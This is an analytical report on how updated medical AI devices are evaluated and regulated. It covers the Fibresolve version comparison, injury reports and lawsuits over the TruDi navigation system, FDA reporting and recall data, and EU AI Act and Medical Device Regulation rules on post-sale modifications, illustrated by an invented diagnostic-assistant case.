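The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of patients. The "thin-slice" group had scans with slices no more than 3 mm thick, which show more detail. Fibresolve's label restricts its use to such scans.

| Group | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: IPF correctly flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| All patients: others wrongly flagged, of 217 | 29 (13.4%) | 26 (12.0%) |
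| Thin-slice: IPF correctly flagged, of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice: others wrongly flagged, of 97 | 17 (17.5%) | 15 (15.5%) |

Across all 300 patients, sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Specificity rose by 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7. The plan had set the margin at −10 points for both measures. Both intervals lie well above that, so version 2 passed.

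Whether it is better than version 1 is much less clear. The two versions agreed on 290 patients. Version 2 made six fewer errors in total, so among the other ten patients it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. (The paper gives a *p*-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions, but that test compares only how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63.)

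The gains also came largely from patients who provide little evidence of how the system performs in normal use. Two of the three additional IPF cases detected had scans with slices thicker than the label allows, as did 163 of the 300 patients overall. Among patients with thin-slice scans, the gain was one patient. The reduction in false alarms disappears if the analysis excludes patients with "unclassifiable" lung disease, whose diagnosis specialists could not agree on even after biopsy and follow-up. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases, so information about lung capacity did not help find early disease.

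Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant, but they still conclude that the additional data "was shown to enhance performance". Ten changed results are too few to support that conclusion.

### How much loss the margin allowed

Version 1 detects 41% of cases, so a drop of 10 points, the full margin, would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds, or eight of the 34. The same margin would be fairly strict for a device that detected nearly every case.

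The researchers based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which for sensitivity was 31%. This is questionable because a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and so permitted a larger loss. The number of missed diagnoses patients can accept in return for an update is a medical question that doesn't depend on the size of an earlier trial.

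The choice made no difference to this update, which would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. It could matter for a later version that loses 5 or 6 points.

The paper reports the non-inferiority test only for all 300 patients, most of whom had scans that the label excludes. For the thin-slice group, a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the lower end of the interval for the difference in sensitivity is at worst about −8 points. Version 2 would probably have passed in that group too, but more narrowly.

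### Why both versions had the same patients

Each version was tested on the same patients, so none could score better simply because it had easier cases. In a paired test like this, only the patients on whom the versions disagree affect the comparison.

Pairing makes the interval for the change in sensitivity about a third as wide as it would have been with two separate groups of 83 patients with IPF. If the same percentages had come from separate groups, the interval would have run from about −11 to +19 points, which extends past the margin.

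Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues give this precision as one reason for their design, which they say offers "maximal internal validity". They also argue that rerunning a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and gets improvements to patients sooner. This argument is strong for IPF, because the disease is uncommon and half of the 300 patients waited more than 213 days between their first assessment and their final diagnosis. A company that needed hundreds of new patients with biopsies for each update would release very few updates.

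Imvaria could have run both versions on a newly collected group of patients and still had a paired comparison. Because it reused the original 300, it learned nothing about other hospitals or newer scanners, which were among the FDA's main doubts about version 1. The newest scan in the test was about eight years old when the study came out.

The study that the FDA required after release could fill this gap. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists 22 active orders for such studies. None is for Fibresolve, although Imvaria may be doing the study under a different arrangement.

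### What happens when a test set is used again

Keeping the test patients out of the training data does not guarantee a fair test, because developers can also learn from published results.

In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues examined version 1's errors on the 300 patients. Those whose IPF it missed had a median lung capacity of 64.5% of the expected value, compared with 54% for those it found. The researchers also reported that patients with IPF were older than the rest and had lower lung capacity. Version 2 then received age and lung capacity as inputs. Doctors have long used both to assess the disease, so Imvaria would probably have chosen them even without this analysis. But a developer using the same method could add an input that happened to matter only in these 300 patients.

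Selection is a greater danger. Suppose a company builds ten new versions, each exactly as accurate as the old one, and releases whichever finds the most cases among the 83 patients with IPF. If each new version disagrees with the old one on five of these patients, chance alone will typically move its measured sensitivity up or down by

√5 / 83 ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The best of ten such results is on average 1.54 times this amount above zero, or about 4 points. The company would see a gain larger than version 2's 3.6 points, but that gain would disappear on new patients. With fifty versions, the false gain would be about 6 points. The same thing can happen over years if a company tests a series of updates on one set of patients and releases only those that do well.

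Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single change specified in advance, so there is no sign that Imvaria selected version 2 in this way. Reusing the same 300 patients once, after a planned change, is a fairly small risk. By a fifth or sixth version, results from those patients would be much weaker evidence. Imvaria could limit the problem by adding new patients to each test while keeping the old ones for comparison.

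### The manufacturer's part in the study

The 2026 paper lists Imvaria among its authors' affiliations. One author, Joshua Reicher, is the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to Fierce Biotech, and was also an author on the 2024 study. The company benefits commercially if version 2 looks better than version 1.

It controlled the choice of model and the analysis, but not the diagnoses, which specialists at the two centres had made years earlier. The margin was already in the plan before the test. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the model's details are proprietary, and they have to ask the researchers for the individual results. None of this is unusual for a medical device, but it is a reason to rely on the counts more than on the paper's description of them.

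### Version 1 as a fallback

Of the 300 patients, 29 had no recorded lung capacity, so version 2 used version 1's model for them. That model flagged five of the eight who had IPF. Among the other 271 patients, the new combined model flagged 32 of the 75 who had IPF. Eight cases are too few to conclude that version 1's model detects IPF at a higher rate.

These 29 patients also made the non-inferiority test slightly easier to pass, because their results could not change. If half the patients had lacked the measurement, though, a new model that lost 16 points of sensitivity would have shown a loss of only about 8 points and might have seemed acceptable. A company that keeps an old version as a fallback should therefore also report results for just the patients who receive the new one.

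The fallback could also help contain an incident, though Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues discuss it only as a way to handle missing data. If version 2 began to give dangerous results, Imvaria could use version 1's model for every patient. Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so the company could presumably make this change for all hospitals at once. Version 1's model would already be in daily use, and the company would know its error rates. A manufacturer that had stored its old version and not run it for a year might find that it no longer worked with the current software.

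Such a rollback would not fix every fault. Version 1's model is also one half of version 2, and both versions use the same software to receive and select scans. An error in that model or software would remain, as would any loss of accuracy from drift.

### Recording which version produced a result

With a fallback, two patients at the same hospital on the same day can get results from different models, and so can a single patient. Suppose a hospital submits a woman's scan before her breathing test, and version 1's model returns "Inconclusive". A week later the hospital submits the same scan with her lung capacity, and the combined model returns "Suggestive of IPF". A doctor who did not know the model had changed might think her disease had progressed.

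According to the FDA's summary of the plan, the updated device will display the inputs that contributed to each result, which provides some help with tracing. A report that lists lung capacity must have come from the combined model. But a report that lists only the scan could have come from the device before the update or from the fallback after it, and a future version 3 might use the same inputs as version 2. The report should therefore state the version, the model used and the values entered. If someone typed a lung capacity of 36% instead of 63%, the error would be in the input, and an investigator who had only the scan could not reproduce the result.

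With those records, the investigator could run the scan through both models to see whether the update had changed the answer. Usually it would not have, because version 1 had already made 70 of the 72 errors that version 2 made on the 300 patients. A wrong result from version 2 is therefore weak evidence that the update was at fault, even if the incident happened the day after the release. The investigator would be looking for harm like the two new errors. The confidence intervals suggest that one was in a patient with IPF whom version 1 had identified and version 2 missed.

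The device identifier could also mislead an investigator. *Fibresolve* (2026), a copy of the product's entry in the FDA's identifier database, gave the model as 1.0 in April 2026. Imvaria may not have released version 2 by then. If the company did not update the entry when it released version 2, a hospital that copied the identifier into an incident report would name the wrong version.

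## Injuries reported after AI was added to a surgical navigation system

Surgeons who operate on the sinuses work very close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold the system for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning.

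Fibresolve's two versions were run on the same patients, but the public evidence on TruDi consists mainly of injury and malfunction reports from before and after AI was added. According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards.

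These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

### The two stroke cases

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph* page. Her surgeon, Marc Dean, used TruDi while widening a sinus opening with a small balloon. She alleges in her suit that the system "misled and misdirected" him and that an injury to a carotid artery caused a blood clot and then a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023, with the same surgeon and system. A carotid artery was also damaged,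 and she had a stroke that day, according to her suit.

Fernihough's suit, which is more detailed about the AI, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

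Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. The FDA does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so the public cannot tell whether it is examining the device.

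Dean's evidence will be hard to weigh because Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees up to 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. Ralph also wanted to investigate Dean's own conduct as one possible cause. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Before suing, Ralph tried to find out what had gone wrong. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) lists her three possible explanations: an error by the surgeon, an error by the doctor who monitored her nerve signals during the operation, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly in its AI. She already had a sworn statement from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company. Her lawyer said the monitoring had apparently worked properly and that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

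Ralph then asked to question a representative of Acclarent under oath about who had supplied the AI, how the company had decided to add it, and whether its own engineers had redesigned the software. A trial court agreed in April 2024, but the appeals court overruled it on 7 June, two weeks before the deadline for her claim. The appeals court held that she had not shown why the benefit outweighed the burden on the company. It also noted that Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier and saying whether the FDA had approved the addition. The court ruled only on the rules for gathering evidence before a lawsuit, not on whether the AI was at fault.

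Two years after the operation, the patient did not know who had made the component she suspected. She later sued, which gives her lawyers more power to obtain documents. But if those documents remain confidential, other hospitals and patients will learn little from them.

### The missing number of operations

Reports of problems with TruDi rose from 8 to at least 100, or at least 12.5 times as many. The second period was longer, roughly four years compared with three, so reports per year rose about ninefold. Chance is unlikely to explain so large an increase. If each report described a separate incident, the total still rose at least sixfold after allowing for the uncertainty in the two counts.

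But the number of reports depends on more than how safe the device is:

reports = operations × incidents per operation × share of incidents reported

The public figures give only the left-hand side. Babic and colleagues identify the same gap in the FDA's data on AI devices generally. They point out that without a "denominator" for how often people use each device, nobody can compare one device's safety with another's. The table illustrates the problem for TruDi, using report counts from the Reuters investigation and invented numbers of operations.

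| Invented scenario | Operations before | Operations after | Reports per 1,000 before | Reports per 1,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows slightly | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Use grows 12.5 times | 8,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Use grows 25 times | 4,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 1 |

The same counts could mean that the risk of a reported problem rose tenfold, stayed flat or halved. Growth in use could explain the whole increase in reports only if surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often per year after the change. A new product can spread that fast, but without sales figures that is a large assumption.

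Growth in use and a higher reporting rate could also together explain the increase in reports. Suppose that surgeons performed 8,000 operations before the change and 40,000 after it, and that the share of incidents reported rose from 10% to 25%. The 8 early reports would represent 80 incidents, and the 100 later ones would represent 400, so the incident rate would be 1% in both periods. Use per year would have grown less than fourfold, which is more plausible than the growth needed if reporting had not changed.

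Staff may well have become more willing to report problems once the company advertised a new AI feature or patients began to take legal action. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident. If hospitals had just started to report more trivial faults, the share of reports that involved an injury should have fallen. The share was one in eight before the change and about one in ten afterwards, which does not support that explanation. But the comparison is very weak because there was only one injury in the first period.

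Even if the incident rate did rise, something other than the AI might have caused it. As a product spreads, surgeons who are less familiar with it start using it, and some may attempt harder operations. The update may also have changed other parts of the software. Some of the later reports may come from hospitals that had not yet installed the update.

If hospitals installed the update at different times, Acclarent could compare incident rates at hospitals that had it with rates at hospitals that didn't yet. A general change in reporting habits would affect both groups, so it would largely cancel out. The company would need each hospital's installation date and number of operations. Without such a comparison, the rise in reports is a strong reason to investigate the update but weak evidence that the AI caused the injuries.

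### What the FDA's database records

The reports are in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and doctors and patients may also send reports. A malfunction that hurts nobody is still reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices. These reports were less complete than reports on devices in general.

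| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

If a report gives neither the date of an incident nor the software version, an investigator cannot tell whether the incident happened before or after an update. In Ralph's case, the date of the update is also unclear. Her lawyer told the court that Acclarent had added the AI "a couple of years" before her operation, but the company announced it in 2021, the year before the operation.

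Most of the 943 reports concerned a few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a home blood glucose monitor for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four most reported types of product account for 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are concentrated, but perhaps no more so than those for other devices.

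The number of reports about a product doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as one man's use of expired test strips. The manufacturer may also have been unusually careful about reporting. A remote monitoring system for hospital patients had only two reports, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone.

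Some faults never produce a report because they can't be seen in any single case. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% chance and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, and only someone who looks at the whole group will notice. The accuracy goal in Fernihough's suit raises a similar problem. If Acclarent did accept 80% accuracy for some feature, one wrong result in five would be within its specification, and a single error would not prove a malfunction.

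### Harm during use, from the device and from its AI

The database classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. The FDA intends "death" for cases where the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused the death. Babic and colleagues found two reports in this category, both about the glucose monitor. In one, the user's wife reported his death, but it later turned out to be unrelated to the device. In the other, a family member said the user had many health problems and did not suggest that the monitor was involved.

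The researchers distinguish between harm during use, harm due to the device and harm due to its AI, each of which requires more evidence than the one before. For TruDi, harm during use is the easiest to establish, because hospital records should show which equipment was in the operating room. Integra argues that the FDA reports show only that harm occurred while TruDi was in use.

To show that the device caused the harm, an investigator would need evidence that TruDi displayed something false and that the surgeon relied on it, and would also have to ask whether the surgeon would have injured the artery anyway. A surgeon can misjudge a position when the display is correct, or notice an error and disregard the display.

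Showing that the AI caused harm requires a further step, and the public descriptions of TruDi do not quite fit the alleged fault. Acclarent said that the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument. A navigation system has to track instruments and match their positions to a scan of the patient with or without AI, so an error in tracking or matching could also have occurred in the older version. But if the AI labelled the anatomy wrongly, a surgeon might misjudge how near the artery was even when the instrument's position was correct. Ralph's lawyers describe the AI as helping to tell the surgeon where he is, which would connect it directly to the alleged fault. The design documents could show which description is right.

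Reuters found the same difficulty with other products. Of at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That count may include ordinary software faults and omit AI errors that the reporters did not recognise. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded after reviewing them that the device had missed only one such event. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed, but declined to explain each incident fully.

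### What a report would need for attribution

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports that link a product to an injury without proving that the product caused it. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the regulators' methods to AI. A report would describe the technical details of the AI system, any other equipment that influenced the result, the sequence of events and the working conditions.

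For a TruDi injury, such a report would list the installed software version and the AI features that were switched on. The hospital would keep the patient's scan, the data used to match the scan to the patient's head, the recorded instrument positions and an image of what the surgeon saw. An engineer could use these records to replay the operation on the versions with and without AI. If both versions displayed the same wrong position, the AI would probably not be the cause. If only the version with AI did, the engineer could change its components back one at a time to find the fault.

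In drug safety, doctors also check whether a reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume it. Nobody can test a stroke this way, but a replay allows a similar test without risk to the patient. A manufacturer could also switch off the AI features at every hospital and see whether incidents became less frequent. That would protect patients if the features were at fault, but as evidence, a fall in reports would have the same weaknesses as the earlier rise.

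Drug regulators grade how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction, from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with separate categories for cases that lack enough information. On the public evidence, the AI's role in either stroke would be hard to rate higher than "possible". A database that used such grades, and updated them as investigations progressed, would be less misleading than one that lists an unrelated death without indicating that it was unrelated.

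### How often manufacturers recall AI devices

A recall, unlike a report, means the manufacturer has acknowledged a problem. The FDA counts corrections as well as removals from the market as recalls, so a software patch may qualify. Outsiders may still not learn the cause, even if the recall contains the harm. Ralph's lawyer, for example, told the court about a voluntary recall but said it came with little explanation.

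In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study cited by Reuters, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 (6.3%) of the devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route.

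That comparison concerns how early the recalls came, so it does not mean that manufacturers recall twice as large a share of AI devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which Lee and colleagues use for comparison, found that manufacturers recalled 10.7% of all 510(k) devices and 4.9% of those for the ear, nose and throat. The overall figure is higher than the 6.3% for AI devices, but the study followed each device for between two and twelve years, and many AI devices are newer.

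The age of the devices also affects the share of recalls that happen early. A device cleared 18 months ago cannot yet have had a recall in its third year, so a group with many recent devices will show mostly early recalls even if its products are no worse. Estimates that account for time on the market are more informative. They indicate that about 3.4% of AI devices were recalled within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. For 510(k) devices generally, Dubin and colleagues estimate 12.6% within nine years. These figures do not suggest that AI devices are unusually prone to recalls overall.

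*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, as TruDi does, had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware can break or overheat for reasons unrelated to a model, so the difference is weak evidence about the AI itself. Among the recalled products, the most commonly reported problems involved how people used the device.

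Recall counts also miss some repairs. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would not include a faulty model corrected in a routine update, and there might be no public record of the incident.

### Alternatives to reports of single events

Babic and colleagues propose two kinds of reform. The more modest one keeps the database but adds quarterly reports from manufacturers. Each manufacturer would state whether it had significantly updated the training data or whether the conditions of use had changed substantially. It would also check whether similar patients received similar results. For instance, a skin cancer program that judged moles by their contrast with the surrounding skin might give false alarms more often to pale patients, and comparing pairs of patients could expose this fault.

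The other reform would add labels, similar to those on food, telling doctors which patients a device had been trained and tested on. Hospitals could then see whether their own patients differ from the test group, though a label would not show that performance had fallen. Babic and colleagues would combine labels with continuous exchanges between manufacturers, hospitals and regulators, who would treat the device as one part of a larger system of care. This approach suits TruDi because the surgeon, the nerve monitoring and the navigation software were all possible causes of Ralph's injury.

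They also suggest that independent investigators should examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate but could delay a warning while other surgeons kept using a faulty device. Filing an early report marked as unconfirmed and correcting it later would be safer. The FDA would need enough specialists to use the results, and Reuters found that one of its main AI teams had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists since early 2025.

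The quarterly reports would have recorded the addition of AI to TruDi only if the rules covered new software features as well as new training data. They also would not have included the number of operations. Babic and colleagues point out that this number is missing, but their proposal does not include it. The FDA already suggests that manufacturers consider tracking adverse events for each update under a change plan. If manufacturers also reported the number of procedures performed with each version, the FDA could calculate whether the rate of reported problems had risen after AI was added to TruDi.

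## European law on AI products that are modified after sale

Erin Ralph, a patient in Texas, could not find out before suing who had supplied the AI in her surgeon's navigation system. A patient in her position in the European Union would depend on three laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, the Medical Device Regulation covers devices and medical software, and the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers. All three have rules on changes after sale, but some do not apply yet.

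An invented case shows how they fit together. In January 2027 a hospital starts using a newly released diagnostic assistant, which reads emergency patients' scans and records and lists five possible diagnoses, the most likely first. On 1 March the hospital edits the system prompt so that busy doctors see only three. On 8 March the supplier updates the weights. Two days later a woman of 34 arrives with chest pain from a blood clot in her lung. The clot is not on the assistant's list, the doctor sends her home, and she suffers lasting heart damage. Repeated replays of her case would give these results:

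| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt (five diagnoses) | Clot listed second | Clot listed fourth |
| New prompt (three diagnoses) | Clot listed second | Clot not listed |

Neither change would have removed the clot from the list alone, and undoing either one would have put it back.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an independent safety check. The diagnostic assistant would be in the Annex I group.

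Many of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(23): definition of substantial modification | Applies since February 2025 |
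| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26: logs and division of duties | Start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| AI Act, Articles 43(4) and 73: planned changes and incident reports | Formally apply since August 2026, but probably have no practical effect yet |
| Medical Device Regulation: significant changes | Applies |
| Change plans for medical devices | Proposed |
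| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |

The Act's postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Articles 43(4) and 73. Article 111(2) also exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed duties start, unless its design changes significantly later. A supplier that sells a system today therefore seems to have no duty to report incidents under Article 73, though no court has confirmed this reading.

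The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier can keep it by leaving the design alone. It may then hesitate to retrain an outdated model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

In March 2027, the missed clot would fall under the Medical Device Regulation and the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act's duties would apply to the same events in 2029 if the assistant had first gone on sale after 2 August 2028 or its design had changed significantly since that date.

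### When a change is substantial

The provider of a high-risk system (the company that supplies it under its own name) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

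A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that under general EU product rules, the modifier need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper comes from a project with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

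The definition is hard to apply to ordinary edits. CERRE describes an employer that uses a vendor's settings page to change how a recruitment system scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. In another example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE does not classify either change with certainty, and asks the EU's AI Office for lists of changes that do and do not meet the definition. It suggests the lists should cover changes to prompts and safety filters as well as weights.

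The hospital's edit is similar to the employer's. The assistant still suggests diagnoses to doctors, so its purpose is the same. But if the supplier had assessed only lists of five, there is a good case for calling the edit substantial, because doctors no longer see a correct diagnosis that the assistant ranks fourth or fifth.

The hospital would then be the provider of that system, and the supplier would no longer be. In the Omnibus, the European Union spelled out the help the supplier would owe the hospital, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the supplier about its edit, so the supplier could test the new weights with the original prompt, see the clot on the list and release the update.

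The supplier might also make a second substantial modification by changing the weights, and so become the provider again. Article 25, which divides these duties, has no specific rule for two organisations that modify the same system in turn.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by including a planned change in the first one, much as US manufacturers can with a PCCP. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial, and so need no new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. According to Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, the first assessment must also have covered them.

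In the US, the FDA reviews every predetermined change control plan, but in the EU most providers of Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessments. They could write a broad plan and approve it themselves. For medical devices that need an independent check, an outside body would examine the plan.

A planned change to one AI system can still cause harm through other systems that use its output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to give patients a risk score before surgery. A second system uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it on newer data under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarms may become less reliable. None of the three systems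 has had a substantial modification, and an investigator who looked only at the alarm system's change history would not find the cause.

Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. CERRE suggests checking for this periodically, though it warns of the extra cost. The check would serve the same purpose as the FDA's comparison with the original version.

CERRE says that a staged rollout could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a high-risk system could need a new assessment before the rollout begins.

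### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system, such as the hospital) must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* interprets Article 12 to mean that a medical system should record model versions, inputs, outputs, times and staff overrides. These records would answer many of an investigator's questions, but Article 12 does not list them for medical systems. A supplier might record the three diagnoses without the prompt that limited them to three. The logging duty could also change before it starts. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on logs, for products whose own laws give equivalent protection. The Commission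 has until August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know the cause can send an incomplete report first.

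The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers indirect harm, such as an injury that follows when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. It uses a counterfactual test to link the fault to the harm. A deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

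For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires suppliers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an assistant regularly missed clots in patients of one ethnic group, that might qualify. The supplier would report this one patient's injury under the Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines.

### Repairing a system before telling the authorities

Article 73(6) of the AI Act requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". The Medical Device Regulation already has almost the same rule for devices, so this part of the problem would arise in 2027.

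The supplier has good reason to act at once, because the assistant may fail to list a clot for the next patient too. But if the supplier overwrites the new weights, investigators may lose the configuration that failed.

The literal text of Article 73(6) restricts investigations that alter a system and does not mention repairs. In its draft, the European Commission interprets the article more broadly and would require notice before any change that could hinder the authorities' assessment. Its examples are software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. Under the draft, rolling back the weights or returning to the old prompt would probably need notice.

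The draft AI Act guidance has no exception for urgent repairs. The Medical Device Regulation has one for a related duty. Manufacturers normally report a safety correction before they make it, but they may act first in an emergency. The final AI Act guidance could include a similar exception. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with the draft, invited comments until 7 November 2025. Later that month, the Commission still described the guidance as in preparation.

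The provider must inform the authorities before beginning a rollback but does not have to wait for permission, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. A provider with a prepared message and the right contact details could send the notice and begin the rollback minutes later. The delay could be longer for a small company that discovers at night that a fault is affecting hospitals in several countries.

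A more serious weakness is that Article 73(6) does not expressly require the supplier to keep a snapshot of the faulty weights after it has notified the authorities. A duty to copy the configuration before changing it would protect the evidence better than notice alone. The law could then let the supplier repair the system first and notify the authorities within a few hours.

The rule also applies only to the provider. Unless the hospital has become the provider, it could restore its old prompt without informing anyone or saving the version in use on 10 March. Nor would the rule cover a company that supplied only the underlying model.

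The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and AI in very large online platforms. It generally does not cover medical devices that use a developer's own model. An order that arrives after the company has repaired the system may also be too late to preserve the evidence.

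A simpler option is for the hospital to stop using the assistant. Its doctors can diagnose patients without it, and the faulty configuration stays unchanged if the supplier also pauses automatic updates. A hospital could not as easily switch off a system that was controlling a patient's treatment.

### Medical device law and the proposed reform

Under the Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. A significant change after sale may need a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell AI models that never change. CERRE cites existing EU guidance that includes a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes, and recommends a similar approach for the AI Act.

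In the invented case, the new weights change how the assistant ranks a life-threatening disease. The supplier should have consulted its notified body before releasing them, unless it had good evidence that the update could not affect safety or performance. The hospital may also have broken the rules by editing the prompt, because anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. The edit could therefore have legal consequences well before the AI Act's rules start.

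In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical devices. A committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments by August 2026, but the Parliament and the member states' governments still had to agree on a text. *The proposed reform* gives 2027 or 2028 as the expected adoption date. Until then, the AI Act's exemption for planned changes does not exempt a manufacturer from a device assessment.

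The paper, co-written by an employee of the device maker Philips, welcomes the plans but objects that innovative changes often cannot be foreseen. It gives two examples of systems that such plans would not fit: a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data, and an AI agent that searches a medical database such as PubMed. The agent's answers can change whenever the database adds a study, even if the manufacturer does nothing, and a plan cannot list studies that do not exist yet.

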